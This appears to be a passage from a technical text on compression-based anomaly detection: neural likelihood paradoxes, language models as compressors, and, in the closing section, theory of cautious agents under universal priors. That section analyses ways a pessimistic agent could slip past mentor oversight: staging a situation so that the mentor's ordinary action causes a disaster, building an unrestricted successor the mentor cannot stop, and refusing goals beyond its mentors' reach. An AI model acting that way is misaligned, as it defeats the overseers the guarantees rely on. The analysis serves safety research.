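Høst-Madsen and colleagues object that similarity distances find anomalies only because real compressors approximate Kolmogorov complexity poorly. Suppose the typical data are fair coin tosses, x is a long training string and y is a new string from the same coin. Neither string helps to describe the other, so their normalised information distance is about 1. The distance is also about 1 if y comes from some other source, because x still does not help to describe it. They think the distance still suits its intended purpose of comparing individual objects.

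A poor compressor can make two strings look clearly related when ideal compression barely shows the relation. For 1,000 tosses of a coin that gives a one 10% of the time, an ideal code needs about 474 bits, of which only about 5 describe the frequency of ones. A training string from the same coin can save those 5 bits, or about 1%, so ideal compression barely distinguishes it from an unrelated string. A Lempel-Ziv compressor takes much longer to adapt to the coin, and the training string spares it much of that adaptation, so the saving is large enough to make the strings look related.

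This objection seems to have no published reply. It is strongest for data that are mostly noise, whereas Keogh and colleagues' successes involve data with repeated shapes. One normal heartbeat helps to describe the next, so even an ideal compressor would give normal beats a lower distance than most abnormal ones. Converting the readings to a few letters also removes much of the noise that would otherwise dominate the code length. But the objection still undermines the general expectation that a better compressor will make the NCD a better detector.

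This objection is weaker against Siboni and Cohen's tree or a code table, which estimate the code length under a model of normal data. Those methods leave out the second term of the randomness deficiency, so they can miss an item that is unusual because it is too regular.

Few recent experiments could settle the matter. Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested a single compressor, Lempel-Ziv, on artificial data, and they expect harder cases to require more powerful compression.

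## Neural networks as codes for images and text

Neural networks compress much better than gzip. A network that assigns probabilities to images or text defines a lossless code, and a detector can use the length of that code in the randomness deficiency, either as the typical model's code length or as a stand-in for the length of the shortest program. This code length alone fails as a novelty score on a simple test with photographs. Subtracting an ordinary compressor's code length fixes much of this failure, but the choice of compressor can determine the result.

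### From predictions to bits

Arithmetic coding turns any model that predicts one symbol at a time into a code. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first symbols in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part belonging to the actual symbol, divides that part according to the predictions for the second symbol, and so on. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the message AIXI. The model in this example gives A a probability of 0.45, so the first interval runs from 0 to 0.45. It then gives I a probability of 0.6, which narrows the interval to between 0.09 and 0.36. After four letters the encoder outputs 0101010, because every binary fraction that begins with these digits lies inside the final interval. A decoder with the same model repeats the divisions and recovers the letters.

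The width of the final interval equals the probability of the whole message, so the code needs less than -log2 P(x) + 2 bits. Training a language model minimises the average of -log2 P for the next symbol, so it also minimises the length of this code.

For images, a network called PixelCNN predicts the colour values one after another and fits this scheme directly. Another network, Glow, is a flow model. It learns an invertible map f from images to noise that follows a standard bell curve, and computes the density of an image x as

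log2 p(x) = log2 p_noise(f(x)) + log2 |det ∂f/∂x|

The second term measures how much f stretches space around x. Stored images have whole-number colour values, so integrating the density over a small cell around each value gives a probability, and therefore a code length. Researchers usually divide the code length by the number of colour values and report the result in bits per dimension.

### House numbers and photographs

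CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and SVHN is a collection of house numbers from Google Street View. Images in both have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 dimensions. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow on CIFAR-10. The average code length was 3.464 bits per dimension for unseen CIFAR-10 photographs, or about 10,600 bits per image, and 2.389 bits per dimension for the house numbers, or about 7,300 bits per image. A detector that flags long codes would therefore rank house numbers as more normal than photographs like those it was trained on.

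The same thing happened with PixelCNN and variational autoencoders, and when the researchers trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. Stopping the training early did not prevent it. The reverse did not happen: a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher probability to photographs. The problem persisted when the researchers forced the stretching term in Glow's formula, which had at first seemed responsible, to be the same for every image.

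A standard formula, which *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) also gives, helps explain the result. If images come from a source Q and the code is ideal for a model P, the average code length is

H(Q) + D(Q||P)

where H(Q) is the entropy of the source, the shortest average length any code can achieve, and D(Q||P) is the relative entropy, the cost of using the wrong code. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on SVHN, it encoded new house numbers at 2.057 bits per dimension, so their entropy is at most about that. The cost of using the CIFAR-10 code is then at least 0.332 bits per dimension, or about 1,020 bits per image. House numbers do pay a large penalty under the CIFAR-10 model, but they are such simple images that the total is still small.

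Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed flagging inputs with unusually short codes as well as unusually long ones, because in high dimensions the point of highest density can be far from nearly all the data. This two-sided test catches many images of house numbers, but it passes any novel image whose code has an ordinary length.

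### Subtracting a compressor's length

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, found that simplicity accounts for most of the variation in these likelihoods. They compared 12 image collections, from plain single-colour images to random noise. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between log-likelihood and compressed file size was -0.90 or stronger. They also averaged noise images over larger and larger blocks, which makes the images simpler without adding recognisable content. The likelihood rose at each step.

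Their remedy is to subtract the size L(x) of the image after lossless compression:

S(x) = -log2 p(x) - L(x)

This is randomness deficiency with a compressor in place of the shortest program. To see how the two are related, let c be the length of a decompressor written for the reference machine U. The decompressor followed by the compressed file is a program for x, so K_U(x|P) ≤ L(x) + c, and therefore

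S(x) ≤ d_U(x) + c

A large S is thus evidence of a large deficiency, though S may be small only because the compressor missed a pattern. For small images, however, this inequality guarantees little, because the compressor's program can be as long as the image. Delétang and colleagues put the programs for classical compressors at a few kilobytes, and an uncompressed CIFAR-10 image takes up only three kilobytes.

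The earlier false-alarm bound holds without this constant if L is the length of a prefix code, but it requires normal images to follow the network's distribution, and real photographs do so only approximately. Serrà and colleagues suggest flagging images with S above zero as one option, but their experiments test only how well S ranks images. They report the AUROC, the probability that a random novel image scores higher than a random normal one, so a value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

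The table gives their results for Glow with three compressors, which from oldest to newest are PNG, JPEG2000 and FLIF. FLIF usually produces the smallest files.

| Training data | Novel images | Likelihood alone | With PNG | With JPEG2000 | With FLIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.083 | 0.787 | 0.974 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces (CelebA) | 0.621 | 0.794 | 0.701 | 0.863 |
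| CIFAR-10 | Varied photographs (TinyImageNet) | 0.663 | 0.710 | 0.875 | 0.716 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | – | 0.841 | 0.493 | 0.997 |

The correction clearly works for house numbers with any of the three compressors. For handwritten digits, FLIF separates the two collections almost perfectly, but JPEG2000 does no better than chance. Serrà and colleagues describe such differences as isolated cases and leave them for later work. They see a slight tendency for better compressors to detect better, but JPEG2000 beats FLIF in two of the four rows. There is no reason to expect better compression always to improve detection, because a shorter L raises the scores of both normal and novel images, and detection improves only if the scores of the novel images rise more.

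They also tried using the smallest of the three file sizes for each image. This made no clear difference, because the FLIF file was almost always the smallest. With PixelCNN++, an improved version of PixelCNN, subtracting the FLIF length reduced the AUROC for TinyImageNet from 0.642 to 0.589.

Compressors can rank image datasets similarly and still score single images differently. *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025) ranks datasets by how well they compress, and the rankings from PNG and several general-purpose compressors correlate at about 0.80 to 0.95. A detector requires much closer agreement, because a difference of 0.1 bits per dimension between two compressors changes the score of a CIFAR-10 image by about 307 bits.

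Another weakness of the experiment is that the normal images were the ones the network had trained on. When Serrà and colleagues scored unseen CIFAR-10 photographs as if they were novel, Glow with FLIF had an AUROC of 0.618. So a small part of the detection may come from the network's familiarity with particular training images.

### Changes of variables and the second distribution

An imperfect network is one possible cause of the house-number result, but the earlier argument of Le Lan and Dinh applies even to a perfect one. If z = f(x) is an invertible change of representation, the density of z is

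p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

so density falls wherever f stretches space. They use this to produce any desired score s(x), provided that s is continuous and stays above some positive number. In one dimension, let

z = ∫ p_X(t)/s(t) dt, from 0 to x

The slope of this map is p_X(x)/s(x), and dividing p_X(x) by the slope leaves s(x). In higher dimensions, changing one coordinate in this way is enough. Suppose readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a new scale stretches the interval from 0.4 to 0.5 to ten times its length. The density there falls to a tenth of what it is elsewhere, so a detector that flags low densities would flag 10% of ordinary readings.

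Fixing the distribution in advance does not solve the problem. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct a map that swaps a normal point with an outlier but leaves the distribution unchanged. The central step rotates the points in a small region about its centre, by an angle that depends on their distance from it. So even if a flow model maps its training data perfectly onto a bell curve, the bell curve alone does not determine which images are unusual.

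This argument applies to continuous data. Stored images are discrete, and relabeling them one-to-one does not change their probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge this, but note that someone still has to choose how finely to divide the data, or how to split text into words. Their theorems also do not show that a change of variables caused the house-number result, and other researchers still attribute it to errors in the trained networks.

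The ratio of p(x) to a second density q(x) avoids this problem. In the example with the stretched scale, both densities fall to a tenth, so their ratio stays the same. A plain density score is a ratio in which q is uniform, and what counts as uniform depends on the coordinates. Stating q explicitly makes this choice visible, but one still has to choose q. Le Lan and Dinh list several candidates, including a blurred version of p and the distribution 2^(-L(x)) that a compressor defines. In the maximum-entropy method of Abolfazli and colleagues, the list of statistics is the corresponding choice.

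The ratio is invariant only if both distributions are transformed along with the data. If the pixels of every image are shuffled in the same way, a perfect model of the shuffled images gives each one the same probability as the original. But PNG relies on similarities between neighbouring pixels, so it compresses the shuffled images badly, and S changes. To preserve S, the compressor would have to undo the shuffling first.

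### Later work on the complexity bias

The bias also appears in newer networks and in other kinds of data. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports it in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The paper proposes a complexity-corrected likelihood ratio that performs comparably to the best detectors based on generative models. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) finds that a model of brain recordings gives its highest likelihoods to completely flat segments, which could come from a disconnected electrode that a hospital would want to detect. The bias may be less of a problem in tables, since *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) sets out to explain why it is rare there.

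Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, object that the complexity estimate can be arbitrary and that some kinds of data have no suitable compressor. They use a flow model to turn an image back into noise and check whether the result looks like independent draws from a bell curve. One statistic compares the distribution of the values with the curve. Another measures correlations between the values, using the fact that the power spectrum of pure noise has a standard deviation equal to its mean. They set the threshold using normal images to control the false-alarm rate. Across several image collections, the method consistently outperformed plain likelihood and a two-sided typicality test.

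This avoids choosing a compressor, but the analyst chooses two statistics instead, and a pattern that changes neither will go undetected. The result also depends on the map the network learned, since Le Lan and Dinh's rotation could swap a typical noise sample with an atypical one. This may matter little for the maps that networks learn in practice, but the theory does not guarantee this.

Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, compares each input with a memory bank of normal data and disturbs the input more the less it resembles that data. This gives normal data the higher likelihoods, as intended. The correction still works when the flow model receives only noise instead of the image, which suggests that most of the detection comes from the comparison with the memory bank.

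More accurate density models do not reliably help either. According to *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025), partly trained flow models do as well as fully trained ones, and mostly better. Benchmarks can also mislead. Bomatter and colleagues cite an earlier detector that separated CIFAR-10 from CelebA faces with an AUROC of 0.999 when its developers enlarged the smaller images, but 0.502 when they shrank the larger ones. Enlarging blurs images, and the detector had apparently been picking up the blur.

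### Language models as general compressors

A second code should ideally recognise many kinds of regularity, and large language models may come closer to this than PNG does. Delétang and colleagues used several of these models with arithmetic coding to compress one gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches, recorded speech and random bytes. The models compressed the data in separate 2,048-byte pieces, while the classical compressors received each dataset whole, which helps them find distant repeats. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

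| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Random bytes | Wikipedia, with the network's size added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 100.0 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2, a stronger general compressor | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 100.0 | 23.0 |
| PNG, for images | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 100.0 | 42.9 |
| FLAC, for sound | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 107.8 | 89.5 |
| Small network trained only on Wikipedia (3.2 million parameters) | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 224.0 | 17.7 |
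| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 103.2 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla (70 billion parameters) | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 100.8 | 14,008.3 |

(The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech.)

Chinchilla was trained mainly on text, yet it compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. It adapts to a new kind of data as it processes it, without changing its parameters. Training on text does not guarantee this ability, since a small network trained on text more than doubled the size of images and sound.

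The last column includes the size of the network itself, which a receiver needs to decode anything. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes 140 gigabytes, or 140 times the size of the data. It saves 14.7 percentage points over LZMA2 on text, so it would need around 950 gigabytes of text to offset its own size. Delétang and colleagues conclude that each dataset has a best model size, beyond which extra parameters add more bits than they save. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) also acknowledges that, strictly speaking, the parameters belong in the total.

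The sender can also transmit the training program instead of the parameters. The receiver then trains an identical network on the data already decoded and uses it to decode the next part. This prequential code has a much smaller fixed overhead, but both sides must repeat the training, which took too much computation for the models in the table. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) takes a third approach, relating the weights of a Transformer (the type of network behind most language models) to programs for a Turing machine. It uses this relation to prove asymptotic guarantees for training objectives based on description length, but these guarantees do not determine how many bits a single record should take.

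A novelty detector does not have to add the network's size to the code length of each record. If the analyst chooses the network before seeing the data, it works like a reference machine, and the Kraft inequality limits false alarms whatever the network's size. The size matters when the network is compared with another machine. An ordinary computer needs the network's 140 gigabytes to imitate Chinchilla's code, so the simplest bound on the difference in code length between the two is about 1.1 trillion bits, compared with 10,000 to 100,000 bits for interpreters of everyday programming languages.

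### Training data in the verdict

A large language model has advantages as a reference machine. It exploits regularities in text, images and sound, and it adds little length to data that has none. Chinchilla, for example, lengthened random bytes by 0.8%, or about 131 bits per 2,048-byte piece. But its training data included Wikipedia, so its result on Wikipedia may partly reflect text it had already seen.

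The effect of this familiarity depends on which term of the score the network supplies. Suppose the typical model uses 2,000 bits to encode each of two passages. The network memorised the first during training and encodes it in 100 bits, but the second is new to it and takes 1,500. If the network stands in for the shortest program, the passages score 1,900 and 500, so the memorised one looks far more novel. If the network is the typical model instead, its short code makes the memorised passage look ordinary.

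A network's scores for individual items depend partly on whether it was trained on them. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) studies how to identify the images a generative model was trained on. Dividing the test statistic by a power of the image's compressed size improves the results substantially, because it removes differences that only reflect how complex the images are. The remaining differences carry information about whether an image was in the training set.

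A pretrained network is therefore much like the machine described earlier with a catalogue of known faults, except that nobody can easily read the network's catalogue. Its contents may suit the task well, since a network trained on many server logs should recognise a familiar attack in a new log. But two laboratories using different networks may be unable to find out why their verdicts differ.

How well a network compresses text also depends on the form in which it receives the text. Most language models receive text as tokens, which are common fragments of words. Splitting text into tokens loses no information, but it changed the results in another of Delétang and colleagues' experiments. A network with 38 million parameters compressed Wikipedia to 6.4% of its original size when given single characters and to 9.0% when given tokens from a vocabulary of 20,000. The smallest network did better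 with tokens, reaching 19.3%, compared with 22.9% for characters. On one gigabyte, the difference for the larger network is 26 megabytes, far more than the length of a program that converts characters to tokens.

### Networks that approximate Solomonoff prediction

A network could in principle learn the universal prior directly by training on the outputs of random programs. With enough capacity and perfect training, its predictions would match those of the corresponding mixture. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues that ordinary language models already do something similar, while *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that they do not. Even if they do, two such networks are computable predictors, so their predictions are not guaranteed to merge.

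Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, ask how much is lost when training is slightly imperfect. Let η be the average number of extra bits the network spends, compared with the ideal mixture, on sequences drawn from that mixture. If sources occur as often as the prior expects, the total squared prediction error increases by at most a constant times η. For a single source μ, however, the increase can be of the order of

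η × 2^K(μ)

and Li and Teng prove that this bound is tight for infinitely many computable sources.

Their proof puts the predictor's errors on sequences that rarely occur in training. Suppose the mixture gives some opening sequence y a probability of 2^(-30), and let η be 0.001. Take a predictor that copies the mixture everywhere except after y, where it gives both possible symbols probability 1/2 at each of the next 1,073,741 steps of one particular continuation. Each replaced prediction adds at most one bit of loss, and only on sequences that begin with y, so the average added loss stays below 0.001 bits. But if a source always produces y and then this continuation, every one of the bad predictions applies. For more than a million steps, the expected symbol and a break in the pattern both have a surprise of 1 bit, so a detector with any higher threshold misses the break.

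Li and Teng suggest that this gap between average and worst case helps explain why language models do well on benchmarks and badly in rare situations. Novelty detection is mostly about rare situations, so the average-case result is of little help there. They also prove an intermediate result for cases where no source is more than C times as common in use as in training, with total error of order log C + Cη. This supports adding artificial examples of rare but important cases to the training data, though engineers can only do that for types of fault that someone has thought of.

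The choice of reference machine also affects this bound more than it affects a code length. Someone has to choose the machine that runs the random programs a network learns from, and K(μ), which depends on that machine, appears in the exponent of the bound. If the shortest program for μ is 30 bits longer on one machine than on another, the worst-case error allowed for the same η is about a billion times larger.

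## Cautious agents built on a universal prior

A detector only judges data that somebody else has produced, but an agent's actions can create situations that nobody has seen before. AI safety researchers want such a system to recognise unfamiliar cases and stay within familiar ones, because people often convey its goals through examples, which don't settle how to treat unusual cases. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, imagine a system that learns to make screwdrivers from 10,000 examples of screwdrivers and 10,000 of other objects. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may also admit extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheaper to make, while a rule that admits only exact copies of the examples would stop production altogether. Taylor and colleagues propose looking for "conservative concepts" between these extremes and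 suggest that good anomaly detection would help, but they don't specify exactly what counts as conservative. A wiki page titled *conservative concept* extends the idea to plans, so that the system would also make its products in fairly normal ways.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that is cautious without a list of dangers. At each step it takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It tries to maximize its total reward, with later rewards counting for less. It starts with a set of world-models, each a possible rule for how the world responds to actions, and gives every model ν a prior weight w(ν). It updates these weights by Bayes' rule as observations arrive.

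A parameter β, between 0 and 1, sets the agent's pessimism. The agent keeps models in descending order of current weight until their combined weight exceeds β. It judges each plan by its lowest expected reward in any kept model, and follows the plan that scores highest. Suppose three models have weights of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. A new shortcut would earn 0.9 in the first two and nothing in the third, while the usual route earns 0.6 in all three. With β = 0.95, the agent keeps two models and takes the shortcut. With β = 0.99, it keeps all three and takes the usual route.

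Such an agent explores very little, so it can ask a mentor, who may be a person or a trusted program, to choose an action for it. Before each action, the agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor according to their current weights, and calculates what the mentor would earn. It defers if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring tends to zero, but they give no bound on how long either takes. They assume that the true world and the mentor's policy are among the agent's models, and that real rewards never fall below some fixed positive number.

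### Unprecedented events

In this theory, an event E is a set of histories, each ending with an action. E happens when the history up to and including the latest action belongs to E, and it is unprecedented if it has never happened before. For example, E could contain every history in which the agent has just switched off a cooling system, and nobody has to give the agent this definition.

Let μ be the true world, and let μ_E be a model that behaves exactly like μ until E happens and then pays no reward ever again. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with a probability of at least

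1 - (1 - β) / w(μ_E)

the agent never causes E for the first time by an action of its own. Either the mentor takes the action that causes E, or E never happens. The theorem assumes that the agent's models include every world that a program can simulate within certain limits of time and memory. The true world must lie within those limits, and recognising E must be easy enough that μ_E does too.

The proof relies on the fact that μ and μ_E make the same predictions until E happens, so no observation before then can change the ratio of their weights. Both weights can shrink if other models predict better by luck, but the probability that they ever fall to 1/c of their initial values is at most 1/c. The models that the agent leaves out have a combined weight below 1 - β, so the agent must include μ_E while its weight is above 1 - β. Any plan that begins by causing E then has a worst-case value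 of zero. The agent chooses another plan or, if every plan has a worst-case value of zero, defers to the mentor.

### Pessimism in bits

Cohen and Hutter allow any prior that gives every model a positive weight. If the weights are 2^(-K_U(ν)), keeping the probability of failure below δ requires

-log2(1 - β) ≥ K_U(μ_E) + log2(1/δ)

The left-hand side measures pessimism in bits. If μ_E takes 1,040 bits on U and δ is 1%, the agent needs about 1,047 bits of pessimism. On a machine V where μ_E takes 300 bits more, the agent needs about 1,347. An agent with V's prior and only 1,047 bits of pessimism has no guarantee, because the formula gives a probability below zero, though it may still avoid E because of other models. The difference in description length between machines adds directly to the required pessimism, and 300 extra bits reduce the permitted value of 1 - β by a factor of about 10^90.

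According to Cohen and Hutter, the weight of the true world is less of a problem than it seems, because the mentor could take the first N actions and the agent could then use the updated weights as its new prior. If μ takes 1,000 bits and this training raises its weight to about 1/2, the weight of μ_E rises in the same proportion, to about 2^(-41), and the required pessimism falls to about 48 bits. But training cannot remove the 40 bits by which μ_E is longer than μ, because the two models make the same predictions until E happens. Those bits roughly measure how hard it is to describe E to someone who already knows how the world works. Their number also depends on the reference machine, and one can choose a machine that makes it arbitrarily large.

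Setting β extremely close to 1 would cover more machines, but the agent would also keep more models that predict no reward whatever it does. The agent may therefore depend on the mentor for much longer.

### AIXI and the dogmatic prior

Cohen and Hutter build on Hutter's theory of AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward under a universal prior over environments. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under this prior, though another may do better in a particular environment. AIXI's optimality is therefore relative to the prior, and so to the reference machine.

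In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter construct machines on which AIXI behaves absurdly. One gives it an "indifference prior". Suppose AIXI counts only the rewards from its first m steps (its lifetime), and each action is a 0 or a 1. Every program on this machine begins with m extra bits, and the machine flips the agent's t-th action whenever the t-th of these bits is 1. Because the prior treats program bits as random, the simulated environment receives random actions whatever the agent does. AIXI therefore expects the same reward from every policy, and its behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. Like the header machine described earlier, this machine lengthens every program, by 1,000 bits for a lifetime of 1,000 steps.

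The other construction, the "dogmatic prior", is more subtle. Choose any policy π that a program can compute, such as always doing nothing. Let ξ be an ordinary universal prior over environments, and let ν be an environment that behaves like ξ as long as the agent follows π but pays no reward after the first departure. The new prior is

ξ' = ν/2 + εξ/2

where ε is a small positive number. ξ' is still universal, because it contains ξ. With ε = 0.01, AIXI gives ν a probability of about 99%, so it expects at most 0.0099 from any departure, even if the other 1% of its belief promises the maximum reward. It therefore follows π whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. If π earns 0.1 and another policy would earn 1, AIXI stays with π.

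In a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit, such a prior can confine AIXI to a policy that gets only one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing at random. An agent that cares only about its next reward is an exception, because the threat of later punishment cannot deter it.

The machine behind this prior needs only 7 bits here (-log2 ε, rounded up) to imitate the original one. The interpreter in the other direction can also be fairly short if π is simple, so requiring short compilers does not reliably exclude this machine. Changing the machine shifts complexities and the bound on total prediction error by at most a constant, but it can permanently alter AIXI's behaviour. Leike and Hutter conclude that no invariance theorem is possible for AIXI.

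The problem also affects the Legg-Hutter score, a proposed measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives it nearly the highest possible score. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds a third bad prior, the "Gödel prior", which stops a computable version of AIXI from taking any action.

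### Evidence that never arrives

In passive prediction, the priors of different machines almost surely merge, because data eventually rule out the false programs on which they differ. But the environment ν makes false predictions only about what happens after AIXI departs from π. AIXI doesn't depart, so it never tests them. While it follows π, ν and ξ give every observation the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights unchanged.

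AIXI can still predict very well in this situation. Its estimate of the reward its own policy earns converges to the true value. Two copies of AIXI with different reference machines could therefore both correctly predict everything they see and still act differently forever. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still cites the dogmatic prior as a notable case of AIXI failing to converge to optimal behaviour.

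Cohen and Hutter's safety guarantee depends on the same mechanism. Their model μ_E also copies the world until a certain action, E, and then withholds all reward. If E is "departing from π", μ_E is the dogmatic environment with the true world in place of ξ. Evidence cannot rule out the threat in either environment until someone takes the action. This persistence is useful when E is a catastrophe and harmful when E is only the end of a bad habit, but the construction is the same for both.

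More exploration would supply the missing evidence. Leike and Hutter discuss the agent BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the optimum on any reference machine. But to do so, it must take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the criterion by entering a trap, because its performance is then compared only with the best possible inside the trap. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites a 2021 proof that any agent guaranteed to become optimal in the long run must eventually try every sequence of actions, including those that destroy it.

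### Learning from a mentor

A mentor can depart from π for the agent. Suppose Cohen and Hutter's agent has the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01. Then about one in a hundred of the world-models it draws is not ν. If the mentor looks better in one of these, the agent may defer. If the mentor then departs from π and still earns a reward, that permanently refutes ν. The guarantee of mentor-level performance holds for any prior that gives some weight to the true world and the mentor's policy, so the dogmatic prior cannot keep the agent below the mentor's level forever.

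It can do so for a very long time, though. If ε is 2^(-100), the agent draws a model other than ν about once in 10^30 steps, so it may never learn better unless something else makes it defer. The repair also covers only what the mentor demonstrates. If the mentor also always follows π, the agent may never discover that another policy is better.

The agent can surpass its mentor when it has seen the alternatives. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, with rewards of 1 and 1/2. However pessimistic the agent is, it takes the better action more than half the time in the long run. An observer testing whether the choices come from a fair coin will eventually be 99% certain that they do not, which would be unlikely if the mentor made every choice.

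But it would also be unprecedented for the observer to become certain. By the safety theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably leaves the last step to the mentor, whose ordinary coin toss then completes a pattern the agent built up. The guarantee therefore covers only who takes the final step. An agent could similarly leave a real system in a state where a normally harmless action by the mentor causes a disaster. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their own agent has this problem, because each mentor inherits the results of others' actions.

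### Stopping complexity

Ebtekar and Cohen propose a simpler agent and an explicit measure of novelty. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of -L, where L is large. An agent used to high rewards therefore has little to gain from a new situation and a lot to lose. The proposed agent maximises expected reward but hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value is -1 or lower. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often but for longer stretches.

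Stopping complexity measures a moment's novelty by the length of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning and halts exactly at that moment. A moment is novel if this program is short, as with "halt when the cooling system first switches off". Each program can halt at only one point in a given history, so fewer than 2^k moments can have a stopping complexity below k bits. The universal prior includes worlds that behave normally until such a program halts and give a reward of -L from then on. Shorter programs give these worlds more weight, which lowers the value the agent expects.

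For any event E that a program can recognise, Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own policy never triggers E before a mentor does if

log2 L ≥ K_U(E) + C

where K_U(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognises E on U, and C is a constant that depends on U. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's bound, this one allows no probability of failure and does not depend on the complexity of the true world. But each extra bit in the description of E still doubles the required L.

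A trivial event makes the cost visible. Let E be "someone has just taken an action", which happens at every step. A more general form of the theorem says that the agent's own policy can cause the n-th occurrence of an event only if

n (log2(n + 1))² > L × 2^(-K_U(E) - C)

Suppose a catastrophe takes 30 bits to recognise and L is just large enough to cover it. Mentors must then control about the first 2.4 million steps, ignoring the length of the program for the trivial event. If the same catastrophe takes 130 bits on another machine, where the trivial event's program is still short, covering it extends this opening period to about 10^35 steps. Mentors must also take over later at step numbers with short descriptions, perhaps the trillionth, because reaching that number is also unprecedented. The reference machine determines which numbers count as simple, as it does with breaks in a run of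 ones.

The choice of machine affects performance much less. Ebtekar and Cohen show that over a long run of T steps, the agent does at least about as well as its best mentor on all but roughly T^(2/3) steps. For a fixed L, their detailed bound depends on the prior only through ln(1/w(μ)). The dogmatic prior multiplies w(μ) by ε/2, which adds only 5.3 to this logarithm when ε = 0.01. The mentors' random visits therefore largely make up for a bad prior's effect on performance, as long as some mentor knows a better policy, but they do not correct the judgement of what is novel. If the machine requires a 1,000-bit header for any program that recognises a particular catastrophe, an L chosen without allowing for the header gives no protection against that catastrophe.

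Ebtekar and Cohen also point out that their agent treats good and bad novelty alike, so it may refuse to achieve anything that its mentors could not. It might also build a successor that lacks its restrictions and that a mentor might be unable to stop. They report no experiments, and the agent is not computable. They suggest adapting neural networks, because recent work indicates that these networks approximate Solomonoff induction. But Li and Teng's worst-case result would then apply to the agent too.
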